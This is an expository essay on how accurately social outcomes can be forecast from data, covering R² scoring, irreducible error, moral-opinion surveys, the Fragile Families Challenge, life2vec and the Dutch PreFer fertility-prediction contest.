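# Empirical limits on predicting social outcomes from rich data

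## What it means for a social outcome to be predictable

Research on the predictability of social outcomes concerns how accurately they can be forecast from data, and how much of the error better data or methods could remove. These outcomes include a family's income, the sales of a song, and the spread of an online message. In most cases studied, forecasts fell well short of certainty, and there is some dispute about what this proves.

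Moral opinion is also a social outcome. Suppose an AI system had to judge a new practice, such as a reproductive technology that no clinic yet offers, by what people would come to think of it. Proposals that an AI act on extrapolated human values raise a version of this problem. We can't say whether the system could predict people's opinions until we specify what it would forecast and how accurate the forecast must be.

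### Collective moral verdicts

A collective moral verdict is the settled approval or disapproval of a practice by most of a society, as shown in surveys, law or custom. Surveys are the easiest way to measure it. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* (2026) gives the latest results from a poll the American company has run every year since 2001. Interviewers ask respondents whether they personally believe each practice is morally acceptable or morally wrong, regardless of whether it should be legal. In May 2026, majorities called nine of the twenty practices acceptable and eight wrong. There was no clear majority on abortion, doctor-assisted suicide or medical testing on animals.

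If a verdict requires 60% instead of a bare majority, the nine approvals fall to four: birth control (83%), divorce (74%), sex between unmarried people (65%) and gay or lesbian relations (62%). Each figure has a margin of sampling error of about five points, so the true figure for gay or lesbian relations could be above or below 60%.

The wording of the question matters at least as much. In May 2025 Gallup found that 64% of Americans considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable and 33% considered them wrong, while 1% volunteered that this was not a moral issue. In the same month the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling institute, offered "not a moral issue" as a third answer. Evans and Corichi (2026), in *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?*, report that 37% chose it when the subject was homosexuality; 39% answered "morally wrong" and only 23% "morally acceptable". The surveys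 also differed in how they named the subject, and Pew's respondents mostly answer online, so the third option may not account for the whole gap. Still, a forecaster who had predicted majority approval would have been right by one question and badly wrong by the other, unless the rules of the forecast had said beforehand that the two permissive answers count together. (They add up to 60%.)

Evans and Corichi found that 9% of Americans consider in vitro fertilisation (IVF) wrong, 42% consider it acceptable and 47% say it is not a moral issue. Perhaps when a once-new practice is fully accepted, many people stop thinking of it as a moral question. A survey that counted only explicit approval would miss this.

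A verdict also depends on the society and the date. According to Pew Research Center's *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely to View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026), 5% of adults in Sweden and 93% in Indonesia consider abortion morally unacceptable. Between 2013 and 2025, the share of people who consider divorce wrong fell from 59% to 30% in Kenya but rose from 53% to 65% in India. Birth control has topped Gallup's list since 2012, and its approval stayed fairly level for most of that time before dropping to a record low in 2026. The definition therefore needs a rule for when a verdict counts as "settled", such as the same majority in five consecutive yearly surveys. That rule would keep one unusual year from overturning a verdict, but nobody could score the forecast for five years.

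### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for forecasts of social outcomes is R², the share of variation in an outcome that a forecast accounts for. To compute it, take the gap between each forecast and the actual outcome, square the gaps and add them up. Then do the same for a forecaster who guesses the overall average every time. The formula compares the two sums:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − forecast)² / Σ(actual − average)²

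An R² of 1 means the predictions have no error, and an R² of 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average. A bad model can do worse than that on new cases, which makes R² negative.

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, prefer R² to other measures partly because it has no units, which allows comparison between different subjects, such as the spread of links on Twitter (which they studied) and the course of people's lives. It also doesn't require an arbitrary cutoff between successes and failures. The choice of task and score can change how predictable an outcome appears. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, showed this by varying only the task and the scoring while using the same month of Twitter data and the same simple model of the size of sharing cascades, the chains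 of reposts that start from single messages. A researcher who computed R² on the whole data set would correctly conclude that 60% of the variation remained unexplained. Another could, also without error, keep only part of the data, score how reliably the model ranked big cascades above small ones, and call the same model "extremely accurate".

Forecasts can also be judged by their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the cases to which she gives a 70% chance come true. Similarly, when she forecasts quantities, the cases for which she predicts 100 should average about 100. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, since a forecaster who knows that half of all practices win approval can assign 50% to every one and be perfectly calibrated without giving any information about a particular practice. A model can also be well calibrated and have a mediocre R². Martin and colleagues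 cite an earlier Twitter model by Bakshy and colleagues (2011) in which forecast and actual cascade sizes agreed almost perfectly on average (an R² of about 0.98), although the model accounted for only about a third of the variation among individual cascades (an R² of about 0.34).

Those two numbers differ because predicting a total is different from predicting individual cases. If each of a hundred practices has an independent 70% chance of approval, nobody can tell which ones will fail, but the number that succeed will lie between 61 and 79 about nineteen times in twenty, because the chance variations mostly cancel out. If a religious revival or a scandal moves opinion on many practices at once, their outcomes are no longer independent, so the variations add up and the total becomes hard to forecast as well. Five practices lost between six and nine points each in Gallup's 2026 survey, which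 might indicate a common cause, though the poll cannot establish one.

A collective moral verdict is hard to classify as either an aggregate or a single case. It combines the opinions of millions of people, so individual peculiarities might cancel out. But if people form their opinions by watching one another, an early accident can push many of them the same way. And for an AI that must rule on one practice in one society, the verdict is a single case, so the AI cannot rely on luck evening out across many cases.

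A model's score means little without a benchmark, a deliberately simple forecast to compare it with. Hofman and colleagues mention a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were in their most-visited location 70% of the time. Guessing that each person is in their usual spot is therefore 70% accurate, and a sophisticated model that reaches 72% improves on the benchmark by two points. For moral opinion, the obvious benchmark is no change. Gallup's figures for the acceptability of gay or lesbian relations from 2022 to 2026 are 71, 64, 64, 64 and 62%. Repeating the previous year's figure would have been off by seven points in 2023, exactly right in 2024 and 2025, and off by two points in 2026. This benchmark is hard to beat in most years, but it cannot predict a shift in opinion, and it is not available for a practice on which no one has ever polled the public.

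Martin and colleagues insist on distinguishing ex ante forecasts from early-observation forecasts. An ex ante forecast uses only what a forecaster could have known before the process began, while an early-observation forecast is made after watching the first part of it. Their example is a film's box-office takings, which are much easier to predict after the opening weekend. The early-observation forecast is usually more accurate, since things that do well at first tend to keep doing well, whatever their merits. But it amounts to predicting that something will succeed because it is already successful, which doesn't help anyone decide what film to make.

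Moral opinion about IVF shows the same difference. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that Australian support for IVF for infertile married couples was 77% in 1981 and 86% in 2001. A forecaster with the first figure could easily have predicted majority support in 2001. Predicting public opinion was harder before 1978, when the first child conceived by IVF was born. According to Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, politicians and the public reacted to the early research with horror but quickly came to approve of IVF once a healthy baby was born, so extrapolating from their first reaction would have given the wrong forecast. An AI that had to judge a practice before its introduction would be in the same position as a forecaster before 1978.

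### Quality and luck

Why should a forecast fail when the data are good? Martin and colleagues offer a very simple model. The success of an item depends on its quality plus luck:

s = f(q) + ε

Here s is success, q is quality, f is the rule that turns quality into expected success, and ε is luck, which averages zero and is unrelated to quality. In this model, quality is a broad term for an item's lasting appeal apart from what others have chosen, and it may depend on the time and the setting. For a moral practice, it might include the harm the practice does, who benefits, and how well it fits the society's religious and political commitments. Luck would include which case happens to reach the newspapers first.

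Now suppose that a forecaster knows the quality of every item exactly, and knows the rule f as well. Some variation in success will remain among items of equal quality. Write F for that remaining variation as a fraction of the total:

F = E[Var(S | Q)] / Var(S) = 1 − R²

F is the average variance of success among items of the same quality, divided by the variance across all items. When luck hardly matters, items of equal quality have nearly the same success, so F is close to 0 and the ideal forecaster's R² is close to 1. R² falls toward 0 as luck comes to determine nearly everything, because knowing an item's quality then barely narrows the range of possible outcomes. Martin and colleagues borrow this contrast from the investment writer Michael Mauboussin, who places tennis near the low-luck extreme, roulette at the high-luck extreme, and most business and team sports in between. The ideal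 forecaster's R² is the prediction ceiling, the best accuracy anyone could reach with that information. Real forecasters will almost always fall below it because they have to estimate quality from imperfect signs and guess at the form of f.

An invented example shows how low the highest possible R² can be. In a large set of moral issues, half have a 70% chance of ending in approval and half have a 30% chance. Overall, half the issues end in approval, so if approval is scored as 1 and disapproval as 0, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A forecaster who knows the exact odds for each issue still faces a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 within each half. So F = 0.21/0.25 = 0.84, and the highest possible R² is 0.16.

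This forecaster has made no error of any kind. She is perfectly calibrated, and no improvement in her model could help her. If she has to name the likelier result each time she will be right on 70% of the issues, against 50% for a coin toss. Yet by the standard score she has accounted for less than a sixth of the variation. Low R² is therefore no proof of ignorance about the odds. The same arithmetic with other odds gives:

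| Chance of approval in each half | Correct calls | R² with perfect knowledge of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 60% | 0.04 |
| 70% and 30% | 70% | 0.16 |
| 80% and 20% | 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% and 10% | 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% and 1% | 99% | 0.96 |

R² also depends on the mix of cases. If every issue in the set had the same 70% chance, the forecaster would still make the right call 70% of the time, but her R² would be 0 because the odds would not vary between issues. An R² from one set of issues may therefore not hold for another. For an AI deciding individual cases, the share of wrong calls, and which ones, might matter more than R².

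### Reducible error, irreducible error and the ceiling

We know the odds in the invented example because we made them up, but a real forecaster with an R² of 0.16 does not know whether she has reached the ceiling or built a bad model, because her results do not separate reducible from irreducible error. Reducible error is the part that better data, measurement or models could remove. Irreducible error is the part that remains however good the model is, given a stated set of information.

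Hofman and colleagues argue that researchers should try to measure the ceiling on predictive accuracy as well as compare each new model with the last. If the best existing model falls far below the ceiling, it makes sense to look for better models or collect more data, but if it is already close, the effort might go into policies that do not rely on accurate forecasts. The ceiling also matters for explanation. If a proposed cause of success accounts for less variation than the ceiling allows, there are probably other causes to find. Where the ceiling is low, researchers should not expect to explain fully why one book became a bestseller and a similar one did not. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, make the same case with an example from weather. If farmers need forecasts that are 80% accurate, and such accuracy is possible only up to ten days ahead, money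 spent on monthly forecasts would not help them.

There is an obvious difficulty, which Hofman and colleagues themselves concede: outside a few special cases, nobody knows how to calculate the ceiling for a complex social system. Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, go further and argue that nobody could ever know that a forecast had reached it. They divide the error in a forecast into four parts:

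error = error from poorly measured inputs + error from a poorly measured outcome + error in the model + chance

Yan and Rahal call the first three epistemic, meaning that they come from a lack of knowledge and could in principle disappear. Only the last, which they call aleatoric, is true randomness. Researchers who describe an outcome as unpredictable have usually shown only that it is hard to predict from the inputs they had. Someone may later measure an input that no one had thought to record or been able to record. Yan and Rahal give the example of epigenetic data, which only recently became practical to collect. They add that calling an outcome unpredictable too soon might discourage policies that use forecasts to prevent harm.

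How much of a prediction's error is irreducible depends on what the predictor knows. In 1969, an ordinary newspaper reader could only have guessed whether the first child born through IVF would be healthy. An embryologist with today's knowledge of the procedure could have estimated the odds much more accurately. The error was irreducible given the reader's information, but the embryologist's knowledge could have removed part of it.

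The size of the chance component also depends on which outcome is being predicted. Yan and Rahal note that a person's vote at the next election is easier to forecast than their vote three elections from now, and predicting whether someone will have a child is a different task from predicting when. The four-part division also assumes that the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same while the forecaster studies it, which is a large assumption for moral opinion over several decades.

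Yan and Rahal seem plainly right that the word "irreducible" is incomplete until someone specifies the information it is relative to. But their standard is severe. By the same reasoning, nobody has established that a roulette wheel is unpredictable, since some instrument might one day track the ball closely enough, yet gamblers without that instrument should still treat the result as chance. A researcher can use a ceiling relative to stated information to decide whether a better model of the same data is worth building, but not whether to collect new data. On that second question, Yan and Rahal's objection seriously weakens the programme that Hofman and colleagues propose.

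If a model achieves an R² of 0.5 on a large body of new cases, the highest R² achievable with the same information must be at least about 0.5, but a model's failure puts no upper limit on what another model might achieve. The most direct way to find such a limit is to run the same social process several times from the same starting point and measure how much the results differ, because no forecast based on the starting point alone could have told the runs apart. Researchers can do this with songs on a website but not with a person's childhood. To study people's lives, they have used a weaker test in which many teams receive the same data and compete to make the best forecast. If no team clearly beats a simple benchmark model, either the data contain little more predictive information or every team has missed it.

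## How well survey data predicted lives in the Fragile Families Challenge

In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict what had happened to American teenagers and their parents from survey answers collected over the teenagers' first nine years. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that no team predicted accurately, and that the best did only a little better than a regression with four variables.

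The survey data came from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study (since 2023 the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study), which follows children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000. Its founders wanted to understand families formed by unmarried parents, so they recruited more unmarried parents than a random sample would contain. Interviewers spoke to the parents around the time of the birth and returned when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. By the age-9 round they also questioned the child and a teacher. On some visits they gave the child vocabulary and reading tests, measured height and weight, and made notes on the home and the neighbourhood. This range of information made the study a good test of whether rich data are enough to predict a life. By 2020 researchers had published more than 750 journal articles using the data.

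### How the Challenge worked

In early 2017 the study's staff had collected the age-15 data but had not yet released them to outsiders, so the organisers could test predictions against answers that no contestant could have seen. They chose six outcomes: the child's school grades, the child's grit (a psychological measure of perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the child's main caregiver had been laid off, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training.

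Each team received a file with 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age 9. For half of the families, the teams also received the six outcomes, so they could train models to predict them from the earlier data. The organisers withheld the outcomes of the other families. They used some of these families for a public leaderboard, where teams could check their progress between March and August 2017. The rest formed the holdout set, and nobody, including the organisers, knew any team's score on it until the contest closed.

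Computer scientists call this design the common task method. The teams could not tune their models to the holdout families, so overfitting, or learning patterns specific to the training cases, would have been an unlikely explanation for a high score. Because all 160 teams scored low, one team's poor choices are also unlikely to explain the result.

The task was still somewhat easier than a true forecast, because the teams could train their models on the age-15 outcomes of other children in the same cohort. They knew, for instance, how common evictions had been in those years, which a forecaster working when the children were nine could not have known.

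### Scores and the four-variable benchmark

Salganik and colleagues report that the best R² on the holdout set was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. The best scores for grit, eviction and job training were 0.05 or 0.06. An R² of 0.23 means the typical error was about 12% smaller than from always guessing the average. For layoffs, it was about 1.5% smaller. These scores are slightly inflated, because the organisers used the same families to pick the best of 160 submissions and to score it.

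The benchmark model was a linear or logistic regression on four variables chosen by a specialist in the field. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education). The fourth, from the age-9 round, was an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it. The best submissions, which could use nearly 13,000 variables and modern machine learning, were only somewhat more accurate than the benchmark, and many submissions were worse.

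The lowest scores, however, are easy to misread because eviction, layoff and job training are yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a model correctly identifies a tenth of families who have a 20% risk of eviction, while the rest have a 4% risk. Its R² would be only about 0.04, even though the high-risk families are five times as likely to be evicted. A charity that could afford to help one family in ten would reach many more of those facing eviction by using this model than by choosing at random. A model with an R² of 0.05 can't confidently predict what will happen to a particular family, but it may still be useful for deciding which families to help.

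### Errors that depended on the family

The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most dissimilar submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. Salganik and colleagues compared squared errors across teams and families and found that the size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. All the teams predicted many children's grades well but did badly on a few children, who tended to have unusually high or low grades. For eviction, the large errors were for families that had been evicted.

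When R² is low, we should largely expect different teams to make similar errors on the same families. A model with weak information keeps its squared errors small by predicting close to the average for everybody. Each family's error then depends on how far that family is from the average, which is the same for every team. Similar errors across teams therefore don't show that some families have lives that no method could predict.

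Combining the submissions did not substantially improve the predictions. If one team had found a signal in the teachers' reports and another in the notes on the home, a combined forecast should have been more accurate than either team's. The teams probably extracted about the same information from the data, either because the data contained no more or because 2,121 training families were too few to reveal the rest.

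Salganik and colleagues find it puzzling that hundreds of articles claim to have learned something from data that yield such poor predictions. If the ability to predict is the test of understanding, social scientists understand child development poorly. But much of their work doesn't require predicting individual outcomes. A researcher can accurately describe the wealth gap between Black and white Americans without being able to predict any one person's wealth. Existing theories may also be correct but incomplete, because they don't explain why lives are hard to predict.

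### What the interviews found

To look for such an account, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, held 114 interviews with 73 people from 40 of the families. They focused on grades, which the study measured as the average of the child's self-reported marks in four subjects, from 1.00 (worst) to 4.00 (best). They deliberately chose many children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's predictions, and some whose grades were close to them. The main interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades. A colleague who knew the actual grades sat in and asked further questions at the end.

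Their analysis starts from children who are "observationally identical", meaning that the survey recorded exactly the same answers for them up to age 9. No model can tell such children apart, so the best it can do is to predict their average grade. The error then divides into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Here Y is the child's grade average, X is the survey record, and f(X) is the model's prediction. The left side is the average squared error. E[Var(Y | X)] is the irreducible error, the variation in grades among children with identical records. The last term, which Lundberg and colleagues call learning error, is the squared gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those children.

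Suppose three children have the same record and grades of 2, 3 and 4, and the model predicts 2.6 for each. The squared errors are 0.36, 0.16 and 1.96, which average about 0.83. The true average grade is 3, and the variance around it, about 0.67, is the irreducible part of the error. The remaining 0.16 is the square of the 0.4 gap between the prediction and the true average. The best possible model would predict 3 for each child, which would remove only the 0.16.

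Dividing the irreducible error by the total variance gives the fraction F from Martin and colleagues' model, with the survey record in place of quality. For grades, the best R² was 0.19, which implies that irreducible and learning error together made up about 81% of the variance, though nobody knows how much each contributed.

The interviews suggested several reasons why children with the same record end up with different grades. One is that a child's life can change after the last measurement. Bella's parents married soon after her birth, both had steady jobs, and her mother remembered an uneventful childhood. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. Charles, who attended an online school, normally worked in the dining room, where his parents could watch him, but during the term that the survey happened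 to cover he worked in the basement and often played video games. The model predicted a GPA of 3.15, but he reported 1.75. His grades recovered after his mother stopped letting him work in the basement.

The two cases have different implications for the ceiling on prediction. Bella's grades fell because her life had changed. The model may have forecast Charles's usual performance reasonably well, and his average grades over several years would probably have been closer to the forecast. Part of the error in his case came from the choice of outcome, so the researchers could have reduced it without knowing anything more about him at age nine.

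Other errors came from circumstances that existed before age nine but that the survey did not record. While Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Her grandparents gave her health insurance and an address that qualified her for a better school. The survey missed this help, and Lola reported a GPA of 3.75 against a forecast of 3.04. For Hennessey, the survey recorded only part of the trouble. Asked at nine how close she felt to her mother, she chose "not very close", the lowest of four options. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house, so her situation was probably much worse than that of most children who gave the same answer. Her forecast was 2.71 and her actual GPA was 1.25.

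Such stories are limited evidence of what caused a child's outcome, because almost anyone's life contains an event that would explain bad grades, and some children whose fathers die do well at school. Lundberg and colleagues took sensible precautions, but 40 hand-picked families cannot show how much of the total error each cause accounts for. The more informative result is that the researchers did not find a short list of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions. The influences that mattered were often peculiar to one child, such as a landlord who built a gym in the basement for a tenant's son, or a wealthy family from another state who mentored a boy. A survey could ask about landlords, but the answer would be irrelevant for nearly everyone else.

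Longer questionnaires also make learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, so almost no two children would have identical records. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, there would still be 500,500 coefficients to estimate from 2,121 children. Adding variables would reduce irreducible error but might increase learning error by more, whereas adding families would reduce only learning error.

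Yan and Rahal suggest that, with better information, life trajectories may one day be trivial to predict. A better survey could have captured Lola's neighbour and Hennessey's fights. It is much less clear what question, asked when Bella was nine, would have revealed that her father would die. Forecasts of moral opinion often must cover decades instead of six years, which leaves far more time for such events.

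### From six outcomes to 484

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the Challenge's organisers had happened to pick outcomes that were unusually hard to predict. They predicted 484 age-15 outcomes from the same study, again using data up to age 9. They started with all 1,616 variables in the main age-15 file, added composite scales, and removed items that would have been hard to compare, especially questions that interviewers asked only some families.

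For each outcome, they tried up to 15,160 models, combining different ways of scaling the data, selecting variables and fitting a model, with many settings of each. They scored each model only on families that had not been used to select it, which avoids the slight upward bias in the Challenge's results. They also spent hundreds of hours cleaning the data, which they believe is far more than any contestant did. Yet for the five Challenge outcomes they repeated, their scores were close to those of the 2017 winners, so careless data preparation is unlikely to explain the Challenge's poor results.

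The median R² across the 484 outcomes was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes it was zero or below. But there was a wide range, and some outcomes were fairly predictable. Cantrell and colleagues compared each result with a benchmark that used only one variable, the one with the strongest linear association with the outcome. These are some of the more predictable outcomes:

| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the selected model | R² with one variable |
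|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Child's weight | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Number of other biological children in the household | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Child has an asthma diagnosis | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Household received food stamps in the past year | 0.32 | 0.24 |

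The median gain over the benchmark was 0.01. Even in the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was only 0.06. The one-variable model did better for 31% of outcomes, which Cantrell and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of picking the best of so many models with limited data.

Height showed an unusually large gain, 0.29, because its benchmark used only the child's sex. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age nine, the two-variable model reached 0.62, the same as the complex model. The complex model's accuracy can thus be explained by boys being taller at 15 and tall children tending to stay tall. A weak benchmark may also explain the large gain for the number of children in the household, but nobody has tried adding a second variable there.

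Most of the outcomes in the table change slowly, so a good forecast can rely heavily on the past, as the no-change benchmark for moral opinion does. But persistence does not fully explain why some outcomes were more predictable than others. Outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the child, and parents remained more predictable even on questions the study had never asked before. This may be because adults lead more settled lives than teenagers, but Cantrell and colleagues could not separate this explanation from other differences between the questions with their design.

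The median R² was 0.06 for composite scales, which combine several answers into one measure, and 0.02 for single items. The material hardship scale, for example, averages 11 items on matters such as hunger, eviction and trouble paying bills. A family might miss a rent payment one month because of a car repair, but such accidents partly cancel out across 11 items. Material hardship and grades, the two most predictable outcomes in the Challenge, were both averages. The advantage of scales is modest, since a randomly chosen scale has a higher R² than a randomly chosen single item 66% of the time.

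### How far the results reach

The Challenge has become standard evidence for the view that lives are inherently unpredictable. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) examine whether it can support that conclusion. They accept the scores as sound estimates for families like those in the study. The ranking of the teams is less reliable. When the organisers repeatedly drew new samples from the holdout families, the winner changed in more than half of the draws for grades and in nearly a quarter for grit. Winning was therefore partly luck, but this hardly affects the main result, because every team did poorly.

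Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that we can infer a limit on prediction itself only if we know that the models were varied enough and the data plentiful enough for the best model to come close to the optimum, and that no important variable was missing. They grant that the 160 teams tried the relevant methods of the time. But the sample of 4,242 families, though large for a study that interviewed people for 15 years, is small relative to the 12,942 variables.

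Cantrell and colleagues' results do not remove the worry that small samples lower the scores. They have used only half of the families so far, which left about 1,700 for training in each round, and often fewer because of missing answers. They will use the other half after peer review. Interviewers' observations of the home, which exist for at most 500 families per outcome, had a median R² of −0.03, which suggests that small samples do lower the scores. Larger samples usually improve accuracy, though each increase helps less.

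The organisers of the Challenge removed genetic and geographic data to protect the families' privacy, and the interviews with Lola and Hennessey show that the questionnaires left out other facts or recorded them imprecisely. These gaps would matter little if the missing facts were closely related to the recorded ones, but nobody can check that without collecting the missing facts.

The six-year gap is probably a more serious limit on what we can conclude about practical forecasting. Social service agencies often need predictions for the next few weeks or months, which leaves less time for a death or a bad school term to change the outcome. Cantrell and colleagues expect accuracy to decline as the gap grows, but nobody has yet measured how quickly. In one respect, though, their test was easier than practical forecasting, because they trained and scored their models on children from the same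 cohort at the same time. An agency has to apply a model to later years, when the patterns in its training data may no longer hold.

The families were also poorer and less secure than Americans in general, and 15 is a volatile age. Results for older people are mixed. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite Zheng and Cheng (2025), who predicted hourly wages for people in their forties with an R² of 0.53 but found total income and employment status hard to predict. Lifespan appears to be harder still. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best model of individual age at death had an R² of 0.013 on holdout data. Most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82, so it largely failed to distinguish people who died early from those who lived to old age. However, it relied on basic social and demographic facts, and a model using medical histories might have done better.

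Freiesleben and Zezulka make the more limited claim that many individual outcomes are predictable to some extent, but that accuracy with the data usually available is very likely to be low, especially for young people in marginalised groups. This seems to me a correct reading of the evidence so far, and it allows for exceptions like wages.

The hardest objection to answer with this study alone is that its methods are old. Contestants in 2017 used the tools of their day, and Cantrell and colleagues deliberately chose similar ones from standard software libraries. They did not test newer systems such as TabPFN, a model trained in advance on many different tables of data so that it can make predictions from a small new one. They also could not test how well prediction works with data on millions of people instead of a few thousand. A larger sample does not guarantee better forecasts. *Births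 are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) found that a small Dutch survey predicted births better than records of the whole population, largely because the survey included a question about whether people intended to have children.

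## Whether whole-population records and newer models predict births better

Small samples and old methods might explain the low scores in the Fragile Families Challenge. Researchers have since tried to predict life outcomes from national records of millions of people, using transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. The clearest test is a Dutch contest to predict births. The best forecasts were moderately accurate, but the newest methods did no better than older ones. Forecasts based on a survey of about a thousand people were at least as accurate as those based on records of the whole population.

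### life2vec and Danish death records

The first prominent attempt was life2vec, a transformer trained on Danish records of work, income and hospital contacts from 2008 to 2015. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) presented it as a reply to the Challenge and argued that highly detailed data do make accurate individual predictions possible.

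Savcisens and colleagues turned each record into a short sentence in an artificial vocabulary and represented each life as a sequence of these sentences. A salary payment, for example, became symbols for the job, industry, municipality and income level, with the date and the person's age attached. The model first learned general patterns by filling in hidden symbols and detecting when events were out of order. The researchers then trained it for particular forecasts.

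The main task was to predict which people aged 35 to 55 would die in the four years from January 2016. On a correlation score where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, life2vec reached 0.41, 11% better than the baselines. The baselines ranged from a life table that used only age and sex to a recurrent neural network, an older kind of sequence model, trained on the same records.

Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reported that the model was more than 78% accurate. This figure presumably gives deaths and survivals equal weight. If it were simply the share of correct predictions, it would be a poor result, because nearly everyone of that age survives four years and predicting that nobody would die would be correct far more often.

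Some of the deaths the model failed to predict resemble that of Bella's father in the Fragile Families interviews. Savcisens and colleagues examined people who died even though the model had ranked them among the most likely to survive. Of the five clearest cases, two died in accidents and the others died of a brain tumour, cervical cancer and a heart attack. Savcisens and colleagues would expect such deaths to be hard to foresee from these records.

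life2vec also predicted how people answered four questions about extraversion. It scored higher than the recurrent network on all four, but the difference was statistically significant on only two. Savcisens and colleagues concluded that much of the model's versatility came from the data. None of this showed whether population records predict a social outcome better than a good survey does, which would require both kinds of data on the same outcome.

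### The PreFer challenge

The PreFer challenge (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands) had both whole-population records and newer models. In 2024, 147 researchers in 41 teams used information up to the end of 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child, biological or adopted, between 2021 and 2023. Births suit such a test because almost every dataset records them accurately, so measurement error in the outcome is unlikely to explain a poor score.

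The survey data came from the LISS panel, which has surveyed a representative sample of Dutch households since 2007. The file had more than 30,000 variables on health, work, values, personality and relationships, including whether people intended to have children. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (Sivak, Pankowska et al., 2024) reports that about 10% of panel members leave each year, and that most of the target group had left before anyone could record whether they had a child. The organisers therefore knew the outcome for only 1,382 people. They gave the teams 987 of these outcomes and kept 395 for the final test.

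In a second phase, 12 teams used government registers, some dating back to the mid-1990s, that covered about 6 million people. The registers recorded income, education, jobs, addresses and partnerships, and linked each person to relatives, neighbours, colleagues and former classmates. They did not record people's intentions, and the organisers withheld data on medical treatment and prescriptions to protect privacy. The teams trained their models on data from about 4 million people, and the organisers scored the forecasts on more than a million others.

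In both phases the organisers put all members of a household in the same dataset, either training or test. Sivak and colleagues point out that a model could otherwise use household details to match a person in the test data to their partner in the training data, and repeat the partner's outcome.

### Scores

The contest used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who actually had one. Recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model correctly identified. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

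F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the register data, about 150 in every 1,000 people had a child. The best model would flag about 175 of the 1,000, and 96 of those would have a child, so its precision was 55%. It would miss the other 54 people who had a child, so its recall was 64%. Its F1 score was 0.59. It would classify about 87% of people correctly, but predicting that nobody would have a child would be correct for about 85%, which is why the organisers did not rank models by accuracy.

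*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* compares the winners with two simple benchmarks. The demographic benchmark used age, sex, education, partnership, whether the person already had children, and the age of the youngest child. The other used only people's stated intentions.

| Forecast | Precision | Recall | F1 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, demographic benchmark | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
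| Survey, stated intentions alone | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Survey, best model | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Registers, demographic benchmark | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Registers, best model | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The R² values of the two best models, 0.53 and 0.35, are far above the 0.03 to 0.06 that the Fragile Families teams achieved for yes-or-no outcomes, and above the scores for most of the 484 outcomes that Cantrell and colleagues studied. The comparison doesn't show that larger datasets caused the higher scores, because PreFer also concerned adults, a different outcome and a shorter period.

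The best models had about three times the F1 of the demographic benchmark, but this overstates their advantage. F1 depends on the cut-off above which a predicted probability counts as "will have a child". The organisers used 50% for the benchmarks, while several teams, including the winner on the registers, tuned the cut-off to get the highest F1. Few people reach a 50% predicted probability on demographic facts alone, so the benchmark predicted births for hardly anyone and its recall was very low. R² is calculated from the probabilities themselves, without a cut-off, and the best register model's R² was a little over twice the benchmark's.

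A benchmark based on stated intentions was much harder to beat. It used people's answers about whether they expected to have more children and within how many years they hoped to have the next one. Only 38% of the submitted survey models scored higher. Predicting a birth for everyone who hoped for one within three years gave an F1 of 0.62. The benchmark did slightly better because it learned that people who hoped for a child in three years' time were much less likely to have one within those three years than people who hoped for one within a year or two.

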